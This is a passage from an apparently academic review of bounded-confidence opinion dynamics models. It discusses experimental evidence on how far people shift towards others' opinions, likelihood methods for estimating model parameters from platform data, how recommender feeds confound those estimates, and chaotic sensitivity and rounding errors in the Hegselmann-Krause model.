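Deffuant and colleagues appealed to common sense for the confidence bound, but psychology has an older basis for it. In *Social Judgment* (1961), Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland argued that people judge a message by comparing it with their own position. The views a person finds reasonable form a latitude of acceptance around that position. Views further away fall in a latitude of non-commitment, where a message doesn't change the person's opinion, and views further still fall in a latitude of rejection. Somebody who wants their country to spend 1 per cent of its income on foreign aid might find 0.8 per cent reasonable, have no strong view on 0.5 per cent, and find zero outrageous.

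The confidence bound corresponds to the outer edge of the latitude of acceptance. Sherif and Hovland also thought that a message in the latitude of rejection could strengthen the opinion it argued against, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. The basic models include a region of no effect but no region of repulsion, so the theory that best justifies the cut-off also counts against their assumption that nobody is pushed away. The latitudes also differ from person to person, while the basic models give every agent the same ε.

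### How far people move

The cleanest laboratory test is Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*. They asked 89 sociology students at the University of Groningen for their opinions on 31 issues, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Each student then saw another person's numerical opinion on one of the issues, rated how much they would probably like that person, and gave their own opinion again. Each student did this with seven to nine people, for a total of 617 usable exchanges.

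Students moved further towards the other opinion the further away it was, and the relationship was roughly linear. If d is the distance in points, the fitted shift is about −4.35 + 0.34d − 0.0009d², and the squared term is too small to distinguish from zero. A student 50 points away from the other person moved about 10 points closer on average. There was no sign of a distance at which influence stopped.

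The fitted shift is negative when opinions differ by less than about 13 points, so students moved slightly away from people who nearly agreed with them. Takács and colleagues suggest that the students wanted to be different, or that the shift was due to chance. Chance is a good explanation, because anyone who starts in exact agreement and changes their answer at all must move away.

Chance could also produce some of the upward slope. Suppose a student whose usual answer is 70 happens to enter 80 and then sees an opinion of 20. If the student enters 70 the next time, this counts as a 10-point move towards the other opinion, even though that opinion had no influence. Errors away from the other opinion increase the recorded distance, so they are more common among the large distances, and errors towards it are more common among the small ones. Only very erratic answering could produce the whole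 slope this way, but measuring how much of it is real requires a group that answers twice without seeing another opinion.

In a second experiment, 100 students exchanged opinions with live partners, 850 times in all. This allows a direct check on the cut-off, because bounded confidence implies that people whose opinions are far from their partner's should be the least likely to change their answer. Among the closest quarter of pairs, 75 per cent of answers stayed the same, compared with about 51 per cent among the rest, with almost no difference between medium and large distances.

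The students knew little about each other and saw no arguments, and they could assume that the other person was a fellow student. Political posts are a different matter. Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, therefore recruited 199 Dutch Facebook users with an interest in politics and showed them screenshots of posts, each 100 to 200 words long, for or against spending on development aid and tax deals with multinationals. They fitted the answers with a formula that covers several rival theories:

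shift = α(1 − γd)d

Here d is the distance on a scale of length 1, α is how persuasive the post is, and γ sets how fast influence fades with distance. If γ is 0, people close the same share of any gap. If γ is between 0 and 1, influence weakens with distance, and if it is above 1, people move away from posts further than 1/γ. The estimates were about 0.21 for α and 1.24 for γ, so influence fades with distance and reaches zero at about 80 per cent of the scale.

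The table compares the average shift towards the other opinion, in points out of 100, calculated from the published estimates.

| Rule or experiment | 20 points apart | 50 points apart | 80 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded confidence (ε = 0.35, μ = 0.2) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Takács and colleagues, opinions from earlier sessions | 2 | 10 | 17 |
| Takács and colleagues, live partners, liking left alone | 5 | 7 | 16 |
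| Keijzer and colleagues, written posts | 3 | 4 | 0 |

In all three experiments, people still moved toward opinions 50 points from their own. The results differ for more distant opinions, and the Facebook estimates are much too uncertain to resolve the difference. A version of the formula without the distance term fitted the answers just as well. The formula also can't represent influence stopping suddenly at some distance, so fitting it could not have revealed such a cutoff.

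Keijzer and colleagues then repeated the study with 272 people and more realistic material, short posts written by participants in the first study. About a third of the participants saw no post on one of the two topics. Their answers changed about as much as the answers of people who saw one, so the posts had no detectable effect. A single post from a stranger may have very little effect. That would be consistent with a small μ, but it would make the shape of the curve very hard to measure.

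How influence changes with the distance between opinions matters a great deal for recommenders, because biased matching without a cut-off only delayed consensus in Sîrbu and colleagues' simulations. If real influence fades with distance but never reaches zero, or grows with distance as it did among the Groningen students, the simulated recommender cannot permanently split a population.

Keijzer and colleagues put their estimates from the first study into a simulation of 50 agents, each of whom hears only from the agents with opinions closest to their own. Over 10,000 runs, letting agents also hear from others with less similar opinions reduced polarisation on three measures. With an invented influence curve, in which even modest disagreement pushes people's opinions further apart, the same change moved the agents to opposite ends of the opinion scale.

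### Changes that distance doesn't explain

In a bounded-confidence model, an agent's response to an opinion depends only on how far that opinion is from its own. In the first Facebook study, the wording also mattered. Keijzer and colleagues wrote two versions of each argument, one stressing harm and fairness, which tend to appeal to the left, and one stressing loyalty, authority and purity, which tend to appeal to the right. In the fitted model, people moved towards an argument in their own side's moral language however much they disagreed with it, and very right-wing people moved away from an argument about harm and fairness even if they already agreed with its conclusion. This model fitted better than the one based on distance alone, but the effect of wording had disappeared when some of the participants answered again a week later.

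People also change their answers for no visible reason. Carpentras and colleagues (2022), in *Deriving An Opinion Dynamics Model From Experimental Data*, asked participants whether they agreed with a statement and how strongly, from 1 to 10, then showed them whether a partner agreed. The partner's influence was real but very weak. Asking for an opinion was enough to shift it, at least on unfamiliar topics. About 4 per cent of the time, people switched sides but kept the same level of certainty, for example from "agree, 8" to "disagree, 8". On a scale from 0 to 1, that is a jump from 0.9 to 0.1. With ε = 0.35 and μ = 0.5, the pairwise rule allows a move of at most 0.175.

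Carpentras and colleagues also found that people with extreme opinions changed much less than people in the middle. In the basic models, an agent at 0.95 is as easy to move as one at 0.5. A simulation that combined these three effects could turn an unpolarised population into a polarised one.

Other models replace the single number with arguments. An agent's opinion is the balance of the arguments for and against that it currently holds, and agents pass arguments to each other. *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (Banisch and Shamon, 2022) tested such a model with survey experiments in which people read a balanced set of arguments about energy sources. The model fitted the measured changes significantly better when it included biased processing, people's tendency to rate an argument more highly when it supports their existing opinion. A companion paper, *Validating argument-based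 opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022), gives a moderate value of about 0.5 for the strength of this bias, where 0 would mean that people accept arguments for and against equally readily.

Suppose a supporter of wind power accepts 60 per cent of new arguments in favour and 40 per cent of those against. After hearing ten of each, the supporter has gained six arguments for wind power and four against, and may support it more firmly. A bounded-confidence model would treat the same balanced material as a moderate opinion, which would either pull the supporter towards the middle or have no effect. Biased processing is a gradual version of the confidence bound, since people discount what they disagree with, but it can make them more extreme without repulsion.

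### Does disagreement push people away?

The best-known evidence for repulsion on social media comes from Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. In October 2017 they surveyed 1,652 Americans who called themselves Democrats or Republicans and visited Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a randomly chosen group 11 dollars to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent voices on the opposing side. Participants did not know what it would retweet when they accepted.

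At the end of the month, the Republicans who had received the offer were 0.12 points more conservative than the other Republicans, on a seven-point scale built from ten policy questions. The Democrats who had received it were 0.02 points more liberal than the other Democrats, which is indistinguishable from no difference. Bail and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.60 points for the 53 Republicans who correctly answered every weekly question about the messages. But they calculate this by attributing the average effect in the whole group of 316 to those 53 people, so it is not separate evidence that more exposure has a larger effect.

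Bail and colleagues also could not identify what caused the Republicans' reaction. They could not rule out that seeing more politics of any kind would have had the same effect, or that people were reacting against elites. The experiment didn't measure how far each message was from each reader's opinion, so a modeller cannot estimate a repulsion threshold from the result, even if the backfire was real.

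Other experiments found little repulsion. *Exposure to extremely partisan news from the other political side* (2023) reports one that paid liberals to read Breitbart and two other strongly conservative sites, and conservatives to read strongly left-wing ones. It found little evidence of boomerang effects on either issues or feelings towards the other side. Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, ran a field experiment on Facebook in which news from the other side made people less hostile to the opposing party. He found no evidence that the political leaning of the news outlets changed people's opinions, either towards the outlets' views or away from them.

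Takács and colleagues tested whether people move away from the opinions of those they dislike. In about half of the exchanges with live partners, students first learned whether their partner had acted selfishly in a cooperation game or chosen to send an unfriendly message. In these exchanges, 8.7 per cent moved away from the partner's opinion, against 7.4 per cent in the others, a difference too small to mean anything. In an earlier version of the paper, *Is there negative social influence?* (2014), Takács, Flache and Mäs report that students in the disliking condition who moved away had started 17 points from their partner, against 38 points for those who moved closer. If large disagreements repelled people, those who moved away would have started further from their partner.

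However, average liking fell only from 60 to 57 out of 100, so participants still slightly liked the typical partner. The partners were anonymous students, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people respond to a politician they have despised for years.

Some older laboratory evidence for repulsion has a different flaw. Researchers showed participants the opinions of an opposing group together with those of their own group, some of whom were more extreme than the participant. Participants who moved away from the opponents may just have been moving towards the more extreme members of their own side, which bounded-confidence agents would also do.

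On this evidence, leaving out repulsion is a reasonable first approximation for ordinary disagreement. The case for leaving it out is weaker for strongly partisan material, where the results conflict. In Bail and colleagues' experiment, Republicans moved away from opposing views after a month of seeing messages that expressed them, but there was little sign of backfire when people were paid to read extremely partisan sites.

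### Who interacts with whom

Platform data cover far more people and disagreement than laboratory experiments do. In *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) examined replies in a politics forum on Reddit over 24 months, replies to Italian tweets about Covid vaccination, and follow links among Twitter users discussing topics such as abortion and gun control. They estimated each user's opinion from the text of their posts or the news sites they linked to, then measured how widely opinions varied among the people that user replied to or followed.

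A user with opinion 0.3 who replies to people with opinions 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5 has a range of 0.3, the distance from the lowest of those opinions to the highest. The range is asymmetric because it extends 0.1 below the user's own opinion and 0.2 above it. Luan and colleagues compared the real ranges with those in randomised networks, where each user keeps the same number of contacts but the contacts are drawn from the whole population.

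The real ranges were narrower by about 0.63 standard deviations for the Reddit replies and 0.59 for the Covid replies, which are usually considered medium-sized effects. Contacts clustered most tightly around the user in the follow networks, which fits the idea that people choose carefully whom to follow but readily reply to people who annoy them.

Ranges were often lopsided in the reply networks. Users at either extreme replied more to people nearer the local mainstream than to people more extreme than themselves. Much of this is because a user at 0.95 has hardly anyone more extreme to reply to, and the randomised networks showed a broadly similar pattern. Even so, a single symmetrical ε describes poorly whom these users engage with.

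A narrower range is also weaker evidence for a threshold than it may appear, because most users' contacts would still span less of the scale than random ones if the chance of replying to somebody fell smoothly with distance in opinion and never reached zero. Luan and colleagues do not claim to have found the form of the decline. Their supplementary figures show that it is irregular, and that replies sometimes peak at some distance from the user's own opinion, perhaps because people reply to argue.

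The Reddit study explicitly measured who interacts and makes no claim about who changes whose mind, which is what ε governs in the model. A user could reply only to like-minded people without being persuaded by any of them, or follow nobody from the other side yet be easily persuaded by the first one they met. An earlier study of the same data tracked opinions over time and found only limited support for bounded-confidence updating. The measured ranges of interaction also can't show whether users avoided distant opinions or the platform's software never offered them. Fitting the model to snapshots confuses ε and γ in the same way.

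### What would settle the shape of the curve

The rule's best-supported claim is that people move towards others' opinions, though they often don't move at all, and a single post may have no measurable effect. Distant opinions didn't repel people in most of these experiments. The cut-off has the least support, since nobody here found a distance at which influence suddenly stops.

But averages over many people could hide sharp cut-offs in individuals. If each person has a sharp cut-off, and the cut-offs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then at a distance d only a share 1 − d of people are open to influence, so the average shift is μd(1 − d). This is Keijzer and colleagues' formula with γ = 1, in which everyone's openness fades gradually. The two populations would give the same average curve, even though each person in the first is not influenced at all by opinions beyond their own cut-off.

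Telling them apart requires a curve for each person, showing how much their opinion shifts at each distance from the opinion they are shown. An experiment would have to show the same people opinions at many randomly assigned distances, including very large ones, on issues they care about. Seven to nine exchanges per person, as at Groningen, are too few. On some issues, participants should answer twice without seeing anybody else's opinion, so that researchers can subtract the changes that happen anyway. If the cut-off is real, each person's shifts should grow with distance and then drop to zero, at a distance that stays roughly the same when the test is repeated weeks later.

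Records of opinion change on platforms are not enough to test the rule. *D-MODD* (2026), for example, estimates how users' opinions on climate change drift depending on their current opinions, but it does not identify what each user had just read.

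## Can the model's parameters be recovered from platform data?

Laboratory experiments can show how far people move, but they don't give the values of ε and μ for the users of a particular platform. Platforms record millions of replies, likes and reposts but rarely record an opinion. The calibration exercises described earlier mostly fitted the shape of a whole opinion distribution, which many different parameter values can reproduce. Since about 2020, a group of researchers, several of them based in Turin, has worked on a stricter method that looks for the parameter values that make the exact record of who interacted with whom most probable.

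### Replacing the cut-off with a probability

The parameters can be estimated by maximising the likelihood, which is the probability that the model would produce the observed data with given parameter values. The original bounded-confidence rule makes the likelihood nearly useless. If ε is 0.3, a meeting between two people whose opinions differ by 0.31 cannot change either opinion. Suppose a researcher measures one opinion slightly wrong, so that a meeting at a distance of 0.31 appears to have changed opinions. Every ε below 0.31 then has a likelihood of zero, even if ten thousand other meetings are consistent with 0.3.

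Monti, De Francisci Morales and Bonchi (2020), in *Learning Opinion Dynamics From Social Traces*, got round this by making success a matter of chance. For the pairwise model, Lenti, Monti and De Francisci Morales (2023), in *Likelihood-Based Methods Improve Parameter Estimation in Opinion Dynamics Models*, write the probability that a meeting at distance d succeeds as

P(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ρ(ε − d)))

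Two agents whose opinions differ by ε have an even chance of influencing each other when they meet. The steepness ρ sets how quickly that chance changes on either side of ε. With ε = 0.3 and ρ = 16, agents whose opinions differ by 0.1 influence each other in 96 per cent of meetings, and those whose opinions differ by 0.5 do so in 4 per cent. As ρ grows, the curve approaches the original cut-off.

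The likelihood of a whole record multiplies these chances together, using P(d) for each meeting that succeeded and 1 − P(d) for each that failed. Software works with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log L(ε) = Σ log P(d), over successful meetings, + Σ log(1 − P(d)), over failed meetings

Suppose three meetings took place, at distances of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4, and only the last one failed. The table gives the probability of each outcome for three candidate values of ε, again with ρ = 16.

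| Candidate ε | Success at 0.1 | Success at 0.25 | Failure at 0.4 | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

If the bound were 0.2, the second success would be unlikely, and if it were 0.4, the failure would be fairly unlikely. The likelihood peaks at about 0.33. Because it now changes smoothly with the bound, software can start from any guess and adjust it step by step to increase the likelihood. The distances change as opinions move, but the starting opinions, μ and the outcome of each meeting determine them at every step.

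### Tests on simulated data

Lenti, Monti and De Francisci Morales simulated populations of 100 agents and tried to recover ε from the simulated data with two methods, maximum likelihood and the method of simulated moments. The second is a common form of the trial-and-error calibration described earlier. It used 200 simulations per estimate and compared each one with the data on 18 summary numbers, such as the average and variance of how many meetings succeeded at each step. These numbers don't include who met whom.

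The median error in the confidence bound ε was 0.013 with maximum likelihood and 0.040 with simulated moments. An error of 0.04 is enough to mistake a bound of 0.25, where opinions form two large clusters, for one of 0.29, where they form one. Maximum likelihood was also about 200 times as fast when the data included every starting opinion and every meeting, but only about twice as fast when the data included only noisy signs of opinions, comparable to hashtags.

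The method requires working out the likelihood by hand, which gets difficult when agents have hidden categories. Lenti, Silvestri and De Francisci Morales (2024), in *Variational Inference of Parameters in Opinion Dynamics Models*, consider a population of followers and a few leaders, who are harder to influence. With 200 agents there are 2²⁰⁰ ways to assign the roles, too many to try. Variational inference starts with a simple family of probability distributions over all the unknowns and adjusts its settings to get as close as possible to the distribution the data imply.

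The best version assigned the wrong role to 6 per cent of agents, compared with 22 per cent for a standard sampling method and 47 per cent for a simulation-based method, which is barely better than random guessing. Its average error in the thresholds was 0.036, compared with 0.125 for the simulation-based method. Here too, the software was given the starting opinions, every meeting and its outcome, and μ.

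Estimates were worst when the population ended close to agreement. If everyone is well within everyone else's bound, nearly all meetings succeed, so the record contains almost no information about where the bound lies.

Both studies fitted a model to data that the same model had generated. This is the right first test, because a method that fails it is useless, but it doesn't show how the estimates behave when real people follow some other rule.

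### Two unknowns at once

Borile and colleagues tested the method knowing everyone's starting opinion, who took part in every meeting and whether it succeeded. Platform researchers are unlikely to have all this information. With μ also known, the method recovered ε with an error of about 0.001 even with ten agents, and the error shrank further as the record grew.

With ε known instead, their estimates of μ were 10 to 15 per cent too high, and a longer record did not remove the bias. The outcomes of meetings give only indirect evidence about μ. Suppose two agents are 0.3 apart, with ε = 0.25 and ρ = 16. Their first meeting then has a 31 per cent chance of success. If it succeeds and μ is 0.1, the gap shrinks to 0.24 and the next meeting has a 54 per cent chance. If μ is 0.5, the gap closes completely and the chance is 98 per cent. If the first meeting fails, neither agent moves, and the record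 so far gives no information about μ. Most of the information therefore comes from sequences with many successes, which tend to produce high estimates of μ. The usual guarantee that such estimates approach the true value as data accumulate doesn't apply, because μ determines which opinions an agent can hold.

I would not worry much about the bias alone. In large populations μ mainly affects how fast opinions change, and a 15 per cent error in that speed is small compared with the slowdown that Sîrbu and colleagues found at γ = 1, where agreement took 2.7 times as long.

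Estimating ε and μ together is harder. For some true values, Borile and colleagues found several pairs of estimates that each fitted better than nearby pairs, connected by a range of pairs that fitted almost as well. A search algorithm can stop at the wrong pair, and when data are sparse or noisy, the right pair fits barely better than the others.

*Change my Mind*, by Pansanella, Morini and colleagues, shows how the two parameters can get confused in a study of real users. The researchers estimated a separate confidence bound for each user of Reddit's main politics forum between May 2018 and December 2019. A text classifier scored each user's posts every month from 0 (anti-Trump) to 1 (pro-Trump). For each user, the researchers took the people that user had replied to and sorted them by how far their opinions were from the user's. They then averaged the user's opinion with theirs one at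 a time, and stopped where the result came closest to the user's actual score the next month. The last person included marked the user's bound.

For example, a user at 0.5 replies to people at 0.45, 0.7 and 0.9, and scores 0.6 the next month. Averaging 0.5 with 0.45, then the result with 0.7, then that result with 0.9, gives 0.475, 0.59 and 0.74. The second average is closest to 0.6, so the bound is 0.2, the distance from 0.5 to 0.7.

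Most users had estimated bounds of 0.2 or below, which the researchers considered low enough to divide the population in the long run. But the procedure assumes that people move halfway towards each person who influences them (μ = 0.5). If the same user had no cut-off and moved only 5 per cent of the way each time, the next month's score would be 0.53, the closest of the three averages would be 0.475, and the procedure would give a bound of 0.05. It therefore can't distinguish a person who listens to everyone but moves slowly from one who listens to almost nobody. The laboratory results suggest that slow movement is common, so I read these low bounds mainly as evidence that opinions changed little from month to month.

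Modellers can at least find out in advance whether a fit could work. *Diagnosing parameter unidentifiability in stochastic dynamics with an application to flocking models* (2026) recommends generating artificial data from the model and trying to recover the known parameter values before collecting real data. The paper tracks how the information about the parameters grows with the length of the record. A longer record will improve the estimates if the information keeps growing, but if it stalls, some combination of parameters will stay uncertain however long the record gets, and the modeller needs a different model.

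### Ten years of Reddit

Researchers with platform data usually don't know users' starting opinions. Monti, De Francisci Morales and Bonchi tried to estimate these opinions together with the model's parameters, using replies and posts on Reddit. When one user replies to another, the original commenter may influence the person replying. When a user posts in a subreddit, one of Reddit's topic forums, the choice of forum gives some evidence of the user's opinion. The model assigns each subreddit a range on the opinion scale, which runs from −1 to 1, and the researchers had to estimate these ranges too.

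The opinion rule comes from Wander Jager and Frédéric Amblard. It has one threshold below which people move together and a higher one above which they move apart, with no effect in between. The software works through the record month by month, using a procedure called expectation-maximisation:

1. From its current estimates of everyone's opinions, it works out how likely each reply is to be a case of attraction or of repulsion.
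2. It adjusts the starting opinions and the subreddits' positions so that the observed replies and posts become more probable.
3. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle, then moves to the next month.

On artificial data from 30 agents, the procedure was tested with four preset pairs of thresholds.

In three of these scenarios, the recovered starting opinions were off by 0.13 to 0.16 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the fourth, where people accept a wide range of views and end in consensus, the average error was 0.34. If opinions were evenly spread, guessing 0 for everybody would give an average error of about 0.5. Comparing likelihoods also identified the scenario that had generated the data almost every time, though less reliably for the fourth.

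Monti and colleagues then studied 375 real users who had commented regularly in the politics forum between 2008 and 2017. The data contained about 90,000 replies among these users and 144,000 posts in 50 related subreddits. The scenario with frequent repulsion fitted worst by a wide margin, and they concluded that backfire is negligible among active participants in Reddit's political discussions. This finding, based on ten years of ordinary behaviour, agrees with most of the experiments on repulsion.

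The result constrains the confidence bound much less. The two best-fitting scenarios were high acceptance, with a wide bound, and "non-commitment", with a narrow bound and a wide zone of no effect. The first leads to consensus and the second to fragmentation, so the fit doesn't settle which of these to expect, which is what a modeller of recommenders most needs to know. High acceptance fitted best overall, but it was also the scenario that the procedure had recovered worst on artificial data.

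The researchers fixed the speed of attraction in advance at 0.001 per reply and the speed of repulsion at a tenth of that. Over the decade, a user with the average 240 replies would close only about a fifth of the gap to the people they replied to. The fit therefore probably depends more on who replied to whom than on users changing their minds.

Monti and colleagues checked the model against the votes that Reddit users give to each other's posts, which the software had not used. As expected, users got better scores in subreddits that the model had placed close to them, but the correlation between score and distance was only −0.127, so distance accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in scores. Some of the estimated positions are also strange. With the forum for Donald Trump's supporters fixed at 1, the forum for Bernie Sanders's supporters came out at a plausible −0.89, but r/Conservative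 came out at −1 and r/progressive at 0.99, so the scale doesn't simply measure left against right.

### Opinions without a ruler

In the Reddit study, Monti and colleagues had the option of fixing a forum's position, which they used to give the opinion scale a chosen meaning, such as closeness to Trump's supporters. Replies alone cannot determine the scale. For example, if the opinions of the earlier agents are halved from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4, and ε is halved from 0.35 to 0.175, every distance and every later movement halves too, so exactly the same meetings succeed at every step. The same meetings also succeed if the scale is reversed, so that 0.2 becomes 0.8.

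In *Comparing Data Assimilation and Likelihood-Based Inference on Latent State Estimation*, Kolic, Monti and colleagues (2025) ran into this effect when they simulated 100 agents with ε = 0.3 and deliberately set ε to 0.2 in their software. The maximum-likelihood method compensated by placing the agents closer together than they were, and its average error in opinion stayed at 0.09, the same as with the correct bound. Kolic and colleagues present this as robustness, and it may be for forecasting who will interact with whom. But for anyone trying to measure ε, it means that a wrong value can fit about as well as the right one.

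The number of clusters depends on the ratio of the confidence bound ε to the spread of opinions, and shrinking both by the same factor leaves that ratio unchanged. But a claim that users ignore anyone whose opinion is more than 0.2 from their own has no meaning until something other than the interactions, such as a survey, fixes the scale.

### Feed or tolerance?

A recommender also makes the parameters harder to recover, even if a researcher knows every user's opinion exactly. In a hypothetical example, two platforms each show a user 1,000 posts, some near the user's opinion and some far from it.

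| | Near posts shown | Far posts shown | Near posts engaged with | Far posts engaged with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1: balanced feed, choosy user | 500 | 500 | 400 (80%) | 100 (20%) |
| Platform 2: filtered feed, tolerant user | 800 | 200 | 400 (50%) | 100 (50%) |

If the data contain only engagements, the two platforms are identical, with 400 near and 100 far on each. Suppose a regulator makes both show equal numbers of near and far posts. Nothing changes on the first platform, but on the second the user now engages with 250 of each. From engagement data alone, a researcher therefore can't tell whether the rule would have no effect or would multiply contact with distant opinions by two and a half.

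More data of the same kind cannot help, because the number of engagements at any distance is the number of posts shown multiplied by the share that the user engages with, and many pairs of numbers have the same product. *Identifiability and Information-Based Inference for Epidemic Transmission Models Under Partial Observation* (2026) defines a parameter value as identifiable if no other value would give the observed data the same probabilities. A parameter can be identifiable from complete records but not from partial ones.

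Software might still return separate values for ε and γ, because the model's formulas assume that contact falls gradually with distance and that influence drops near the confidence bound. A program could therefore attribute the gradual part of the pattern to the feed and the drop to the user. If real feeds have thresholds, or real tolerance fades gradually, the program would attribute the parts wrongly without warning.

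Two of the methods above would also give opposite errors on the same filtered feed. Monti and colleagues' model assumes that a user could have interacted with any other user active that month. If a feed or a comment ranking hides users with distant opinions, people will reply mostly to those with similar opinions, and the model's estimates will either put their tolerance too low or place their opinions too close together.

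Lenti and colleagues adapt their likelihood to records that contain only successful meetings, such as retweets. This version fills in the missing failures by assuming that every pair of agents was equally likely to meet. Suppose that opinions are evenly spread, ε is 0.2 and ρ is 16, but a recommender introduces only agents who are 0.05 apart. About 92 per cent of meetings succeed. Under the assumption of random meetings, this high success rate makes the agents look very tolerant and gives an estimate of about 0.31 for ε. With random matching, the population would split in two if ε were 0.2 but would agree if it were 0.31. The recommender has hidden the disagreement by matching only similar agents, so an analyst who trusted the estimate would think that the public needed no protection from division.

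The difficulty goes away when the record includes the failed meetings and who took part in them. The likelihood then depends only on the probability that each meeting succeeded, given that it took place, and not on the recommender's reasons for arranging it.

### Homophily or influence

Social scientists faced a version of this problem before they studied feeds. When two friends both start sharing posts against a new tax, one may have persuaded the other (influence), they may have become friends because they already distrusted the government (homophily), or they may both have seen the same news report. In 2011, the statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed that researchers generally cannot separate influence from homophily using observational network data when friendships depend on unmeasured traits.

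A recommender makes it harder to separate persuasion from the effect of seeing similar posts, because it shows similar posts to people with similar tastes. Two such people can change their opinions in the same month without influencing each other, but if they follow each other, the change looks like persuasion.

*Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) studies VKontakte, a Russian social network, and finds that likes by people two steps away in the network help to predict whether a user will like a post. This may be because the platform passes popular posts along, but the researchers call that explanation conjectural because they could not see users' feeds or the ranking. They also acknowledge that they cannot fully control for homophily.

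*Improving control over unobservables with network data* (2025) proposes a partial solution that uses homophily. People who choose to connect are probably alike in ways that no dataset records, so a researcher can compare connected people who did and did not receive a treatment. This works best when people choose their connections selectively. On a platform that suggests accounts, some links result from suggestions based on past behaviour, which may be a poorer guide to unrecorded traits than people's own choices.

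### Records that would separate them

The missing information is ordinary and, in principle, platforms could supply it.

| Record | What it would separate |
|---|---|
| Every post shown to each user, including the ignored ones | The user's tolerance from the feed's filtering |
| The posts that the feed could have shown but didn't | The recommender's preference for similar opinions from a shortage of different ones |
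| Opinions measured several times by survey | Being persuaded from merely clicking or replying |
| A share of posts chosen at random | Influence from homophily |

A list of recommended posts is a poor substitute for a record of the posts a user saw. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a personalised news service, points out that an article can be on a user's list without ever appearing on the screen. It recommends logging what was displayed in every part of the app, together with reading time. If a feed lists 500 distant posts, of which only 250 appear on the screen, and the user engages with 100 of those, the user's tolerance is 40 per cent, but an estimate based on the list would be 20 per cent.

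Outsiders are least likely to get the second record. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) describes access to both shown and unseen posts as the main advantage of a simulated platform over a real one.

Even complete logs would reveal little about the bound if the feed never showed distant posts. If every post a user sees is within 0.1 of their own opinion and ρ = 16, at least 99 per cent of these meetings should succeed whether the bound is 0.4 or 0.5, so the two values would be hard to distinguish from the logs. The random posts solve this, because they reach distances that the recommender avoids and because nobody's tastes determined who saw them. They need not take up much of the feed. If users engage with about 20 per cent of distant posts, 400 randomly chosen ones would be enough to measure that rate to within about 4 percentage points. A single user might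 take months to see that many, but a group of users with similar opinions could do so in a day.

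## How much of the result comes from the modeller's choices?

Even if a platform released all of these records and a researcher used them to measure ε to within 0.01, the measurement might still be too rough to predict whether a population in the Hegselmann–Krause model will agree. Hegselmann and Krause's 2002 analysis suggested that the model's behaviour changes smoothly as ε grows. In *Bounded Confidence Revisited* (2023), however, Hegselmann calls the transitions wild and chaotic, and a population that agrees at one value of ε can break up at a larger one.

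### More open-minded, less agreed

Six agents are enough to show this. They start at 0, 0.3, 0.34, 0.66, 0.7 and 1 and all update at once.

| ε | Opinions after round 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.15, 0.21, 0.43, 0.57, 0.79, 0.85 | Everyone agrees on 0.5 |
| 0.345 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.325, 0.675, 0.79, 0.79 | Two camps, near 0.25 and 0.75 |
| 0.37 | 0.21, 0.325, 0.40, 0.60, 0.675, 0.79 | Everyone agrees on 0.5 |

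At ε = 0.33, the agent at 0 does not influence the agent at 0.34, which moves inward to 0.43. At ε = 0.345 it does, and the agent at 0.34 moves outward to 0.325 instead. The same happens on the other side, which leaves the two middle agents 0.35 apart, just too far to influence each other, and the group splits. At ε = 0.37, more agents on the opposite side also influence those near the middle, which outweighs the pull from the ends. The group agrees at every value of ε from 0.32 upwards except those from 0.34 to just under 0.35.

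Large populations show such reversals too. Lorenz (2006), in *Consensus Strikes Back in the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Continuous Opinion Dynamics*, spread a population evenly over about a thousand possible opinions and lowered ε step by step. At 0.3 everyone ended up in one central cluster. At 0.19 the population split into two large clusters with a small one between them. At 0.174 consensus came back, and from there down to 0.152 the outcome switched irregularly between consensus and three clusters. Consensus also came back in a simulation with 1,001 evenly spaced agents, but not in one with 101. Kurz (2025), in *Equivalent bounded confidence processes*, reports that Hegselmann has since found a case in which a slight increase in ε turns a consensus into five clusters.

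Hegselmann's remedy is a procedure that finds every value of ε at which the result changes for a given set of starting opinions. The modeller runs the model at one value and finds the smallest distance, in any round, between two agents who did not influence each other. Nothing changes until ε reaches that distance, so the modeller tries that value next. For three agents at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the only such values are 0.3 and 0.6. Below 0.3 nobody moves. From 0.3 up to 0.6 the agents agree after two rounds, and from 0.6 upwards they agree after one. Kurz and Molignini (2025), the latter in *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, have each proved that the number of such values is always finite.

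These reversals are a bigger problem for some recommender studies than for others. Lorenz notes that random starts still generally produce more clusters at lower ε, even though individual starts often break this trend. Sîrbu and colleagues used the pairwise rule and averaged 100 random starts for each setting, which should smooth out most of the jumps, so their finding that biased matching raises the ε needed for consensus is fairly safe from this objection. A study that uses simultaneous updating and a single value of ε is more vulnerable to it, and Zhao and colleagues kept ε at 0.45 throughout.

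### Rounding errors

Finding the complete list of values requires exact arithmetic, which ordinary programs don't use. They store numbers in binary with a limited number of digits, so they can't represent 0.2, 0.6 or 0.8 exactly. A standard program therefore computes 0.8 − 0.6 as 0.20000000000000007, slightly more than its stored value for 0.2.

Suppose six agents start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with a confidence bound of ε = 0.2. In exact arithmetic, each agent is influenced by its neighbours, and the population ends up as two camps of three. In a program, rounding error can put the agents at 0.6 and 0.8 slightly more than 0.2 apart, which breaks the link between them but leaves the other neighbours linked. The top two agents then move to 0.9, and the others never influence them again.

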